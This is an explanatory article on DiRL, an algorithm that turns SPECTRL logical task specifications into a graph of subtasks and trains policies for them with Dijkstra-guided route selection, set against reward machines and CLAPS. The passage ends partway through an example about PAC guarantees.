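# DiRL: Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications

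## What problem does DiRL address, and what had been tried before?

DiRL is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. Most reinforcement learning starts from a numerical reward that somebody has written for the task, but DiRL starts from a logical formula. It breaks the formula into subtasks, trains a neural network for each subtask it needs, and searches for a sequence of subtasks with a high chance of success. Kishor Jothimurugan, Suguman Bansal, Osbert Bastani and Rajeev Alur presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021). They spelled the name out as "Dijkstra guided RL", after Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an article for the magazine *Communications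 of the ACM*.

All four authors were then at the University of Pennsylvania. Jothimurugan, the first author, later wrote his doctoral dissertation there under Alur, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Bansal was a postdoctoral fellow mentored by Alur and has been an assistant professor at Georgia Tech since January 2023. She works in formal methods, which use logic to specify systems and prove things about them. Her stated long-term goal is trustworthy AI, which she wants to reach by making it simpler to build safe and reliable systems. She is not certain that logic will achieve this. Her abstract for a talk at India's Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), names the lack of guarantees as a key obstacle for reinforcement learning and says that logic can address some of the trouble, but then adds "or can they?"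 to question that claim.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning typically models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution η over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. (For continuous states, P is a probability density.) The next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot that moves about a building, the state might be its position (x, y) and the action a speed and a direction. One run produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, and so on. A policy is a rule that picks each action based on what the agent has observed.

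The learning algorithm is not given the transition probabilities. It can reset a simulator or the real robot to a starting state and then run it one action at a time. It also needs a reward function r(s, a), which scores each action in each state, and it searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. When runs have no fixed end, that total is usually a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

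Someone has to write the reward function, r. In the tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue that this job mixes two problems: stating what the agent should do and choosing numbers that help it learn to do it. In the 2026 article, they give the example of a warehouse robot, which may never move if it is rewarded only for avoiding obstacles and may take dangerous shortcuts if deliveries are rewarded too heavily.

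### The nine-room example

DiRL uses a building of nine connected rooms to illustrate the difficulty. The agent starts at S0, in the bottom-left corner. S1 is in the top-left corner, S2 in the bottom-right and S3 in the top-right, and an obstacle O stands between S0 and S1. The agent must reach S1 or S2, then S3, always avoiding O. Walls block the direct way from S2 to S3.

In their conference slides on DiRL, Bansal, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) write a reward function for this task by hand. It needs a global variable, count, which starts at 0. Whenever the agent is in O, the function returns −10. If count is 0 and the agent is in S1 or S2, the function sets count to 1 and returns 0. If count is 1 and the agent is in S3, it sets count back to 0 and returns 1. In all other cases, it returns 0.

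The reward function's −10 penalty for touching the obstacle can make a policy that usually succeeds score worse than one that does nothing. If each run stops at the first success and there is no discounting, a policy that completes the task in nine runs out of ten and touches the obstacle for one step in the tenth has an average reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. An agent that never moves earns 0. With a smaller penalty, the agent may earn more by crossing the obstacle, because it can still collect its 1 at S3 after passing through O, even though the task forbids O.

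In the 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues name three difficulties in turning a task like this into a reward, and the function from the slides has all three. One is that the reward is sparse. The agent gets a positive reward only after completing both legs, which may take a long time if it starts by moving more or less at random. Until then, a near miss gets the same reward as an attempt that comes nowhere close. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which gives partial reward for progress, for instance by increasing the reward as the distance to the goal falls.

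The task also requires memory. In the middle of the building, the right direction depends on whether the agent has already been to S1 or S2. A reward of the form r(s, a) cannot depend on this, since the position is the same either way, so the programmer had to introduce count. The policy also needs this information as an input to distinguish the two stages.

Standard algorithms can also be short-sighted in choosing between subtasks, a problem DiRL calls myopia. Suppose the whole task were to reach S1 or S2 while avoiding O. A standard algorithm learns to go to S2, since no obstacle lies on the way, and this works well. But if the task continues to S3, an agent that still goes to S2 gets stuck, because walls block the way on from there. The hand-written function treats S1 and S2 alike, and a more careful programmer working from the task description alone could do no better, because the description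 doesn't include the walls. The agent has to find out by trying that the way is blocked.

### The SPECTRL language

DiRL takes its formulas from SPECTRL ("Specifying Tasks for Reinforcement Learning"), a language from 2019. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, build it on predicates, which are tests on a single state. "Reach S1" is true of any state inside S1, and "avoid O" is true of any state outside O. Users can define any basic predicate that a computer can evaluate on every state, and can join predicates with "and" and "or". Four constructs turn predicates into specifications, which are formulas that are true or false of a whole trajectory. Below, b is a predicate; φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are specifications; and the trajectory is finite, with states s₀ to sₜ.

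| Formula | When the trajectory satisfies it |
|---|---|
| achieve b | At least one of the states s₀, …, sₜ satisfies b |
| φ ensuring b | The trajectory satisfies φ, and every state from s₀ to sₜ satisfies b |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | For some i < t, the part from s₀ to sᵢ satisfies φ₁ and the part from sᵢ₊₁ to sₜ satisfies φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | The trajectory satisfies φ₁, or φ₂, or both |

The first two correspond to the operators "eventually" and "always" of temporal logic, the older family of logics for statements about sequences of events. Bansal, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a keynote paper of 2022, uses the nine-room task as her example too. With all its brackets the formula is:

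((achieve (reach S1) or achieve (reach S2)) ; achieve (reach S3)) ensuring (avoid O)

This formula has no counter and no −10 penalty. A trajectory that touches O before completing the task fails, however well it does otherwise. An infinite trajectory satisfies a formula if some finite prefix of it does, so "always avoiding O" only means avoiding O until the task is complete. The language has no loops ("repeat this until…") or conditionals.

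The learning problem is now easy to state. Let D_π be the distribution over trajectories that a policy π produces. The aim is a policy

π* ∈ argmax_π Pr_{ζ ∼ D_π} [ζ satisfies φ],

that is, one that maximises the probability that a trajectory ζ satisfies the formula φ. The policy may use the whole history of the run so far, which allows for memory.

If the number of steps has a fixed limit, the designer can express this objective as a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. In the tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues show that the policy with the highest expected reward is then also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. But this reward is about as sparse as a reward can be, and practical research before DiRL largely focused on finding something easier to learn from.

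### The SPECTRL algorithm: one shaped reward

The 2019 work also includes a learning algorithm with the same name as the language. The algorithm compiles a formula into a single shaped reward, which is then used by an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

The compilation starts from a numerical score that the user gives each basic predicate. The score is positive exactly when the predicate is true, and it increases with the margin by which it holds. For example, the score for "reach x" can be 1 minus the distance to x, and the score for "avoid O" can be the distance to O. The score of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' scores, and the score of an "or" is the larger.

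Next the compiler builds a task monitor, a finite-state machine with numerical registers. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that must reach point q and then point p while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel in the tank. The monitor's state records whether the robot has yet to reach q, has reached q, or has finished at p, and one intermediate state checks that the constraints still hold before the robot goes on. Four registers record how close the robot came to q, how close it came to p, and its smallest distance from the obstacle and lowest fuel level so far. The reward for a run that reaches the final monitor state is the smallest of these four numbers, so it depends on the part of the task the robot handled worst.

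The algorithm adds the monitor's state and registers to the policy's input so that the policy has the memory it needs. It also gives the policy an extra kind of action for choosing which moment in a run counts as "reached q" when several qualify.

Runs that never reach the final monitor state still need a useful reward, because without further shaping they would all get minus infinity. For a run that ends in an earlier monitor state, the shaped reward is

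α + 2C(d − D) + L.

Here α is the run's best score for moving on to the next monitor state, which measures how close it came. C is an upper bound on the size of α. The number d is the depth of the monitor state where the run got stuck, measured along the longest path from the start, and D is the greatest depth in the monitor. L is a lower bound on what a finished run earns. Since α lies between −C and C, it can differ between runs by at most 2C, which is what an extra stage is worth, so getting further never lowers the agent's reward. A finished run always earns more than an unfinished one.

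This approach works for sparse rewards and memory. An earlier method, Xiao Li and colleagues' TLTL, used the score of the whole formula as the reward and had no monitor. In the 2019 experiments, it did poorly when the right action depended on where the robot had already been. The SPECTRL algorithm learned to visit up to five places in order. It even learned a task with the same structure as the nine-room example, in which the robot had to reach either of two places and then a third while avoiding an obstacle. But that robot moved in an open plane, where it could reach the third place from either of the first two.

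Walls change this, as the shaping formula shows. S1 and S2 lie at the same depth in the monitor, so the agent earns the same bonus for reaching either. After that, if "reach S3" has the usual distance score, α measures the straight-line distance from the agent to S3, ignoring the walls. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid S2. In the DiRL paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues say SPECTRL scales poorly because it does not split the learning problem into simpler ones or plan over the stages of the task. The first reason needs qualifying, since SPECTRL does have a separate small network for each monitor state, though it trains them all together on a single reward for the whole task.

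### Reward machines

A second line of work began in 2018 with the reward machine, a finite-state machine that changes the reward function as high-level events occur. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note that people usually write reward functions as programs but give the agent only the numerical output. A reward machine also gives the agent the reward function's structure.

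Their running example is an agent that must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up coffee. When the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward. A user-supplied labelling function detects these events. The nine-room task can be written the same way, with one machine state for "has been to S1", another for "has been to S2", and a reward of 1 for reaching S3 from either state.

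Reward machines resemble task monitors, but they have no registers and so cannot store quantities such as how close the agent has come to an obstacle. They do allow loops and conditionals, which SPECTRL lacks. The user can write a reward machine by hand or translate a formula into one.

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to add its current state u to the policy's input and run any standard algorithm. Toro Icarte and colleagues' first method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), learns more by reusing experience. A Q-value q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. QRM keeps a separate set of Q-values for each machine state and uses every step to update all of the sets. Suppose the agent reaches the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary algorithm would learn only that going to the office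 doesn't help the agent get coffee. QRM also updates the Q-values for u₁, the state in which the agent already has coffee, so the agent learns the way to the office before it needs to go there.

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) is a later and simpler form of the same idea. After each real step, the algorithm works out what the reward and next machine state would have been for every possible current machine state. It feeds these synthetic experiences to a single learner that takes the machine state as an input. When the Q-values fit in a table, QRM and CRM behave identically. With neural networks they differ, because QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM needs just one.

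The hierarchical method, HRM, comes closest to DiRL. It trains a separate low-level policy for each transition of the machine, with a bonus for causing that transition and a penalty for causing a different one. A high-level policy learns from the machine's rewards which transition to attempt next. In the nine-room building, HRM would train low-level policies for going from the start to S1, from the start to S2, and from each of these to S3. The high-level policy would have to learn that S1 is the better first stop.

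HRM is also short-sighted, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out. Each low-level policy tries to complete its transition as quickly as possible, regardless of the effect on the next stage. In their example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even though using another would make the whole trip shorter, so HRM can settle on a worse policy than CRM does. They also propose shaping rewards automatically by planning over the reward machine as though the agent could bring about any event at will. In the nine-room task, this would not help the agent choose between S1 and S2, because S3 is one event away from each in the reward machine.

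In the DiRL paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues object that reward-machine methods are model-free both in ordering the stages of a task and in low-level control, such as steering through a doorway. A model-free method learns what to do directly from experience, while a model-based one estimates what leads to what and then plans. The researchers accept that model-free learning does better on low-level control, but they think it is wasteful for ordering the stages, since the specification already lays out most of that structure. They suggest that this is likely why QRM and HRM fail on complex specifications.

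This criticism is about how much experience the methods need. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with a table of Q-values converges to an optimal policy in the limit, so it would eventually learn to avoid S2. Their proof requires the agent to visit every combination of state and action infinitely often, and it does not extend to neural networks and continuous positions, the setting DiRL addresses. Like HRM, DiRL has a separate policy for each subtask, but it derives a graph from the formula, estimates how often each trained policy succeeds, and uses those estimates to compute a route through the graph.

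## How does DiRL turn a formula into a graph of subtasks?

DiRL turns a formula into an abstract graph before training begins, using one rule for each of the four SPECTRL constructs. Each vertex stands for a region the agent may have to reach, and each edge stands for the subtask of getting safely from one region to another. Any route from the start to a final vertex is one way to do the whole task.

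### What an abstract graph contains

An abstract graph has six parts:

- a set of vertices, U
- a set of directed edges between vertices, E, which never form a cycle
- an initial vertex, u₀
- a set of final vertices, F
- a map β from vertices to subgoal regions, so that β(u) is the set of states that vertex u stands for
- for each edge e, a set Zₑ of safe trajectories, which are the finite trajectories that the agent may follow along that edge

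Subgoal regions can overlap and need not cover the whole state space. Two vertices can even have the same region. If the task is to visit S1, then S2, then S1 again, the graph has two vertices for S1. The graph handles memory this way, since the edge the agent is on shows which visits it has already made.

A trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … satisfies the graph if there is a path u₀ → u₁ → … → uₖ and a list of times 0 = i₀ ≤ i₁ < … < iₖ such that:

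1. uₖ is a final vertex;
2. at each time iⱼ, the agent's state lies in the region β(uⱼ);
3. the piece of the trajectory from time iⱼ to time iⱼ₊₁ is a safe trajectory for the edge uⱼ → uⱼ₊₁.

Since i₁ may equal 0, an agent that starts inside the first region has already reached it. Each later region takes at least one more step. Nothing the agent does after time iₖ matters.

The learning problem, which Jothimurugan and colleagues call abstract reachability, is now to find the policy most likely to produce a trajectory that satisfies the graph. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes each edge more simply as a reach-avoid task, where the agent must get from one set of states to another while staying inside a set of safe states. The original definition uses safe trajectories rather than safe states because the safety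 condition can change partway along an edge.

### The four construction rules

DiRL starts with the innermost parts of the formula and works outwards. The formula "achieve b" becomes a graph with two vertices and one edge. The initial vertex stands for the whole state space, and the final vertex for the states where b is true. Every finite trajectory is safe for the edge, because there is no constraint yet.

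For "φ ensuring b", DiRL keeps the vertices and edges of φ's graph. It restricts every region except the initial one to states where b is true, and every edge's safe set to trajectories on which b is true at every point.

For "φ₁ ; φ₂", DiRL deletes the initial vertex of φ₂'s graph. It replaces each edge that left this vertex with one copy from each final vertex of φ₁'s graph. Only the final vertices of φ₂'s graph remain final.

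For "φ₁ or φ₂", DiRL merges the initial vertices of the graphs for φ₁ and φ₂ and leaves the rest unchanged. The final vertices of both graphs stay final, so the agent can finish in either.

The nine-room formula, ((achieve (reach S1) or achieve (reach S2)) ; achieve (reach S3)) ensuring (avoid O), uses all four rules:

| Part of the formula | Vertices | Edges | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| achieve (reach S1) | start, S1 | start → S1 | S1 |
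| achieve (reach S2) | start, S2 | start → S2 | S2 |
| the two joined by "or" | start, S1, S2 | start → S1, start → S2 | S1, S2 |
| achieve (reach S3) | start, S3 | start → S3 | S3 |
| the last two rows joined by ";" | start, S1, S2, S3 | start → S1, start → S2, S1 → S3, S2 → S3 | S3 |
| the whole formula, with "ensuring (avoid O)" | the same four | the same four, along trajectories that avoid O | S3 |

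The sequencing step turns the single edge start → S3 into two edges, because S1 and S2 are both final at that point. The finished graph has four vertices and four edges. The paper draws the initial vertex as S0, while the formal rules define it as the whole state space. This makes no difference, since every run begins in S0.

Sequencing needs extra bookkeeping when the two halves have different constraints. Take the formula (achieve (reach S1) ensuring (avoid O)) ; (achieve (reach S3) ensuring (avoid P)), where P is a second obstacle. The point that divides the trajectory between the two halves can come well after the agent reaches S1. After reaching S1, the agent can therefore cross P and then O and still succeed, because the dividing point can fall between the two obstacles, but it fails if it crosses O and then P.

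While building the graph, DiRL also keeps a set of terminal trajectories for each final vertex. These are the trajectories the agent may follow after reaching that vertex, while the constraints of the current part of the formula still apply. In the example, a safe trajectory for the edge S1 → S3 is a terminal trajectory of S1, which avoids O, followed by a trajectory that avoids P.

The safety conditions on edges do not get more complicated as formulas get longer. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that each condition is either one predicate that holds throughout or one predicate followed by another. A program can track this with one bit that records whether the first predicate has held so far.

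### Why the graph is equivalent to the formula

Theorem 3.4 of the DiRL paper states that, for every SPECTRL formula φ, an infinite trajectory satisfies φ if and only if it satisfies the graph built from φ. The graph has at most |φ| + 1 vertices, where |φ| is the number of operators in the formula (`achieve`, `ensuring`, `;` and `or`).

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, with four cases. It relies on the lemma that a finite trajectory satisfies φ exactly when it follows a path to a final vertex and then ends with one of that vertex's terminal trajectories.

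- For "achieve b", both conditions amount to at least one state satisfying b.
- For "ensuring b", the pieces along the path and the terminal piece together cover every state in the trajectory. Requiring b on each piece is therefore the same as requiring it everywhere.
- For "or", a path that leaves the merged initial vertex enters one of the two original graphs and can never cross into the other.
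- For ";", the part that satisfies φ₁ ends with a terminal trajectory, and the part that satisfies φ₂ begins with a safe trajectory to one of φ₂'s regions. Joined together, these two pieces are a safe trajectory for one of the new linking edges. In the other direction, any safe trajectory for a linking edge splits into two such pieces.

The theorem then follows. If an infinite trajectory satisfies φ, some finite prefix does too, and the lemma gives a path to a final vertex. Conversely, if a trajectory reaches a final vertex, the single state in which it arrives always counts as a terminal trajectory, so the prefix that ends there satisfies φ.

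A policy with the best chance of satisfying the graph therefore also has the best chance of satisfying the formula. But the theorem does not cover how useful the graph is for learning, and two formulas with the same meaning can have quite different graphs. SPECTRL allows "or" between predicates as well as between specifications, so a user could also write the first stage of the nine-room task as achieve (reach S1 or reach S2). The same trajectories satisfy this version, but the construction rules turn it into a single vertex whose region combines S1 and S2. The whole graph becomes a line of three vertices and two edges. The problem of myopia then returns, because DiRL has no separate edges to S1 and S2 to compare. Users who want DiRL to choose between the rooms have to put the "or" outside "achieve".

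### How large the graph gets

The graph can have fewer vertices than the bound of |φ| + 1. It has one initial vertex plus one for each "achieve" in the formula, and the other three constructs add none. The nine-room formula has six operators, so the bound is seven, but "achieve" appears only three times, so the graph has four vertices.

A graph that is small relative to its formula can still be large if the formula is long. SPECTRL has no "and" for combining whole tasks, so a user who wants the agent to visit several rooms in any order has to write out the possible orders. Three rooms have six orders, which take 18 uses of "achieve" when written in full. Five rooms have 120 orders, which take 600. Grouping orders that begin with the same rooms reduces the number of uses, but it still grows very fast as rooms are added.

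Edges matter more than vertices for the cost of training, because DiRL trains up to one policy per edge. The theorem does not bound the number of edges, but a short calculation from the construction rules shows how it can grow. Suppose a task has k stages in sequence and the agent can choose among m alternatives at each stage. The graph has km + 1 vertices. The first stage adds m edges from the initial vertex. At every later stage, each of the m previous vertices needs an edge to each of the m new ones, which adds m² edges. The total is m + (k − 1)m². For a task with five stages, this gives:

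| Alternatives per stage | Vertices | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 18 |
| 5 | 26 | 105 |
| 10 | 51 | 410 |

The formulas in DiRL's main navigation experiments avoid most of this growth. They string together up to four segments, and in each segment the agent must visit one of two corner rooms and then a single goal room. Because every second stage has only one alternative, each segment adds just four edges. In his dissertation, Jothimurugan lists 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges for the five formulas. The longest formula has eight stages, and its graph would have 30 edges if every stage had two alternatives.

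### How the graph differs from task monitors and reward machines

All three structures divide a task into stages, but they differ in where they come from and what their nodes stand for.

| | Abstract graph | Task monitor | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A program, from a SPECTRL formula | A program, from a SPECTRL formula | A user by hand, or a program that translates a formula or learns from data |
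| What a node stands for | A region of states to reach | The subtasks completed so far | A stage of the task, with its own reward function |
| Cycles | None | Only from a node to itself | Any |

The abstract graph is closer to the task monitor, which Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its construction rules are very similar, and also merge initial states for "or" and link final states to successors for ";". But in a task monitor, the agent works on a subtask at a node, looping back to that node until it finishes. At the start of the nine-room task, the agent is at the same node whether it is heading for S1 or S2, and the SPECTRL algorithm has one network for that node. In the abstract graph, heading for S1 and heading for S2 are separate edges, so DiRL can train a policy for each and compare how well they work.

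Reward machines are more expressive than abstract graphs. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can, and a machine with no terminal states can describe a task that never ends. An abstract graph has no cycles, so a run can pass through each vertex at most once. A user can still ask for three round trips between two rooms by writing all six legs into the formula, but cannot ask a robot to keep fetching boxes until a bin is full without knowing in advance how many boxes that will take.

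SPECTRL also lacks conditionals, because its "or" leaves the choice to the agent, whereas a conditional would make the next subtask depend on something the agent observes in the environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues believe their approach could support both conditionals and repetition.

### What the graph leaves out

DiRL builds the graph using only the formula and the regions the user has defined, with no information about walls, distances or how the agent moves. Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the same five navigation formulas in a 16-room building with every door open and in one with some doors blocked. The graphs were the same in both buildings, although the blocked doors ruled out many ways of doing the tasks.

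A region can also contain states from which the agent cannot continue. Ambadkar and colleagues address this problem by refining the graph automatically. In the nine-room graph, the routes through S1 and S2 look equally good because each has two edges and every edge has the same condition, to avoid O. The graph doesn't show that the edge S2 → S3 is blocked.

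## How does DiRL learn the subtasks and choose a route?

DiRL learns which edges the agent can use by training policies for them and measuring how often each policy succeeds. It converts the success rates into edge weights and runs a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm on the graph. Training alternates with the search, which uses the measured success rates to pick the next edges to train.

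### From success rates to costs

A route works only if the agent completes every edge along it, so a natural score for a route is the product of its edges' success probabilities. Dijkstra's algorithm adds costs instead of multiplying probabilities, and logarithms convert one into the other. Jothimurugan and colleagues define the cost of an edge e from vertex u to vertex u′ as

c(e) = −log P(e; πₑ, ηᵤ).

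Here πₑ is the edge policy, ηᵤ is the distribution of states in u's region from which the agent starts, and P is the probability that the agent reaches the region of u′ along a safe trajectory. With natural logarithms, an edge's cost is 0 if its policy always succeeds, about 0.69 if it succeeds half the time, and infinite if it never succeeds. No cost is negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires.

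The cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs:

c(ρ) = −log P₀ − log P₁ − … − log Pₖ₋₁ = −log(P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₖ₋₁).

Since −log x falls as x rises, the cheapest path is the one with the highest product of probabilities.

### Why DiRL does not train every edge first

To train a policy for the edge S1 → S3, DiRL needs starting states in S1. The user supplies starting states only for the whole task, and where the agent enters S1 depends on the policy that brings it there. A policy trained only from the middle of the room may fail from the doorway. This is a problem for the simplest plan, which would be to train a policy for every edge, measure them all and then run Dijkstra's algorithm once.

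Training everything first also wastes effort. If the agent can hardly ever reach a region, there is little point in learning to leave it.

### The algorithm step by step

DiRL keeps a record of the vertices it has processed, the paths it has found to each vertex and the edge policies it has trained. At first it knows only the path of length zero to the initial vertex, which costs nothing. It then repeats these steps:

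1. Among the unprocessed vertices, pick the vertex u with the cheapest known path.
2. If u is a final vertex, stop and return the path policy for that path.
3. Otherwise, run the trained policies along the path to find the induced distribution, the spread of states in which the agent arrives at u.
4. Train a policy for each edge that leaves u, starting from states in this distribution. Add the extended paths to the record and mark u as processed.

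For the initial vertex, the induced distribution is the environment's distribution over starting states. For a later vertex, it is the distribution of the state in which the agent first completes the last edge of the path, counting only runs that complete every edge on the path. Each policy on the returned route therefore trains on the same distribution of starting states that it will encounter when the agent follows the route.

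The path policy follows the first edge policy until the agent reaches the next region, then switches to the second, and so on. It has to store which edge the agent is on.

### The nine-room example

Suppose training in the nine-room building produced these invented success rates: 0.90 for S0 → S1, 0.95 for S0 → S2, 0.90 for S1 → S3 and 0.05 for S2 → S3. DiRL would proceed as follows.

| Vertex processed | Edges trained | Cheapest known paths to unprocessed vertices |
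|---|---|---|
| S0 | S0 → S1, S0 → S2 | S2 at 0.051; S1 at 0.105 |
| S2 | S2 → S3 | S1 at 0.105; S3 through S2 at 3.047 |
| S1 | S1 → S3 | S3 through S1 at 0.211 |
| S3 | none, because S3 is final | |

DiRL chooses the route through S1, which succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. A greedy learner that committed to S2 because it was easier to reach would succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. DiRL also tries S2 first, but it keeps the path to S1 and goes back to it when the next edge from S2 turns out to have a low probability of success.

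DiRL trained all four edges here. It would have trained only three if S0 → S1 had succeeded 50% of the time and S2 → S3 had succeeded 90% of the time. After processing S2, the path to S3 would have had a cost of 0.157 and the path to S1 a cost of 0.693, so DiRL would have stopped at S3 without training S1 → S3. In general, DiRL never trains the edges out of a vertex if its path to that vertex is less likely to succeed than the route it finally returns.

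### The reward inside each edge

DiRL trains each edge policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which still needs a reward. The most direct choice is 1 for a run that completes the edge safely and 0 otherwise, but this is sparse. In an appendix, Jothimurugan and colleagues give a shaped version that uses the same kind of numerical predicate scores as the SPECTRL algorithm. When the agent moves to state s′, it receives

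R = (score of the target predicate at s′) + min(0, score of the safety predicate at s′).

For the edge S1 → S3, the target score rises as the agent gets closer to S3. The safety term is zero while the agent satisfies the safety predicate and can only lower the reward when the agent violates it.

An edge's safety condition may change partway from "avoid O" to "avoid P". As long as the agent has avoided O so far, the safety term on that edge can penalise only a state inside both obstacles. Once the agent has touched O, the term depends only on whether the agent avoids P.

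The user therefore still has to design part of the reward. The earlier example of a score for "avoid O" was the distance to O, which is zero inside O and never negative. With that score, the safety term would always be zero and the agent would receive no penalty for crossing the obstacle, so the user needs a score that drops below zero inside O. The size of the penalty also matters, as it did in the hand-written reward.

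DiRL limits the damage from a bad reward by basing each edge's cost on how often the policy completes the subtask safely, instead of on the reward it collects. A policy that regularly passes through O gets a high cost even if it earns a high reward. A reward based on straight-line distance to S3 can still lead an agent into a wall, but DiRL can then choose another route if the graph has one.

### A lower bound on success

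Theorem 4.2 of the DiRL paper links the path cost to the user's formula. For a path ρ that ends at a final vertex, the path policy satisfies the abstract graph with probability at least exp(−c(ρ)). Since satisfying the graph is equivalent to satisfying the formula, the same bound holds for the formula. The proof is a short chain:

Pr[the run satisfies the graph]
≥ Pr[the run satisfies the graph along ρ]
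≥ Pr[the agent completes each edge of ρ in turn, switching at the first safe arrival]
= P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₖ₋₁
= exp(−c(ρ)).

The first inequality holds because the agent might satisfy the graph by accident along some other path. The second holds because a run can occasionally count as a success even when switching at the first safe arrival does not work, if the run can be validly divided at a later visit to the same region.

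The joint probability can be written as a product even if the edges do not succeed independently, because P₁ is conditional on completing the first edge. It is the probability of completing the second edge from the states in which the agent arrives after completing the first. By the Markov property, the agent's earlier history does not affect what happens next once its arrival state is fixed.

In the nine-room example, the theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 0.81 if the edge probabilities are exact. It does not bound the gap between this and the success probability of the best possible policy. It also holds for bad routes, such as the one through S2, for which it guarantees only 0.0475.

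### Why the route may not be the best one

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when every edge has a fixed weight. In DiRL, the weight of an edge leaving a vertex depends on how the agent reached that vertex, so the shortest path to a vertex may be a poor start for the rest of the task.

Suppose the agent can reach a region V through either X or Y and must then go on to a goal. These numbers are also invented:

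| Route to V | Chance of reaching V | Chance of reaching the goal from there | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| through X | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| through Y | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

This could happen if the agent arrives from X on the wrong side of an obstacle. When DiRL processes V, it compares only the chances of reaching V, so it picks the route through X. It then trains the edge from V to the goal on arrivals from X and gets a success rate of 20%. It never retrains that edge on arrivals from Y, so it returns a policy that succeeds 19% of the time, even though another policy would succeed 81% of the time.

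Jothimurugan and colleagues call their processing order "an effective heuristic", and in the 2025 tutorial they acknowledge that DiRL does not guarantee optimality. In return, DiRL trains each edge at most once. If it trained a separate policy for every route leading to an edge, the number of policies would grow quickly. For a task with five stages and two alternatives per stage, the graph has 18 edges, but there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 combinations of an edge and a route leading to it. With five alternatives per stage, there are 105 edges and 3,905 combinations.

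Even separate policies for each route would not guarantee the best result. DiRL trains each edge policy only to complete its own edge, so training does not reward the policy for entering the next region at a point that makes the next edge easier. This is a milder form of the short-sightedness in the hierarchical reward-machine method (HRM).

### Estimates and certificates

DiRL estimates each policy's success probability by Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the policy many times and counting successes. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 test runs, its true success rate could easily be 0.85 or 0.95. For a route with two such edges, the product of the true success rates could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.90. Longer routes accumulate more error, and choosing the route with the highest estimated success probability favours routes whose estimates are too high.

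CLAPS, a later method introduced by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replaces the estimates with proofs. It uses the same abstract graph, but trains a policy together with a certificate for each edge. The certificate is a function that gives every state a non-negative number, which is at most 1 in the starting region and at least λ in the unsafe region, where λ is greater than 1. Until the agent reaches its target, the number must fall on average at every step. A number that starts at 1 or below and tends to fall in this way has at most a 1/λ chance of ever climbing to λ, so the agent reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that accounts for how many steps the agent would need to reach the unsafe region.

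This guarantee holds from every state in the starting region, so it does not depend on how the agent got there. CLAPS can therefore multiply the bounds along a path without using induced distributions. However, it needs the environment's governing equations and the distribution of the random noise, whereas DiRL needs only a simulator.

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS in a nine-room building with random disturbances. They failed to certify one policy for the whole trip. When they split the trip into three edges, they certified success rates of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which together guarantee that the whole trip succeeds at least 33.0% of the time. The real success rate may be much higher, since none of the plotted trajectories of these policies touched an unsafe area. They acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight and that the algorithm may fail to return any policy.

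### What any learning algorithm can guarantee

Some of the guarantees DiRL lacks are impossible for any reinforcement learning algorithm to provide. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Given an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, a PAC algorithm must use a finite number of samples to return a policy that is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

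In the 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues show why this is impossible for a task as simple as "eventually reach s₁" when there is no time limit. Consider two environments in which the agent starts in s₀:

- In environment A, action a₁ keeps the agent in s₀ forever. Action a₂ takes it to s₂, where each further step has a tiny chance x of leading to s₁.
- In environment B, action a₁ has the chance x of leading to s₁ each time the agent tries it. Action a₂ takes the agent to s₂, where it stays forever.

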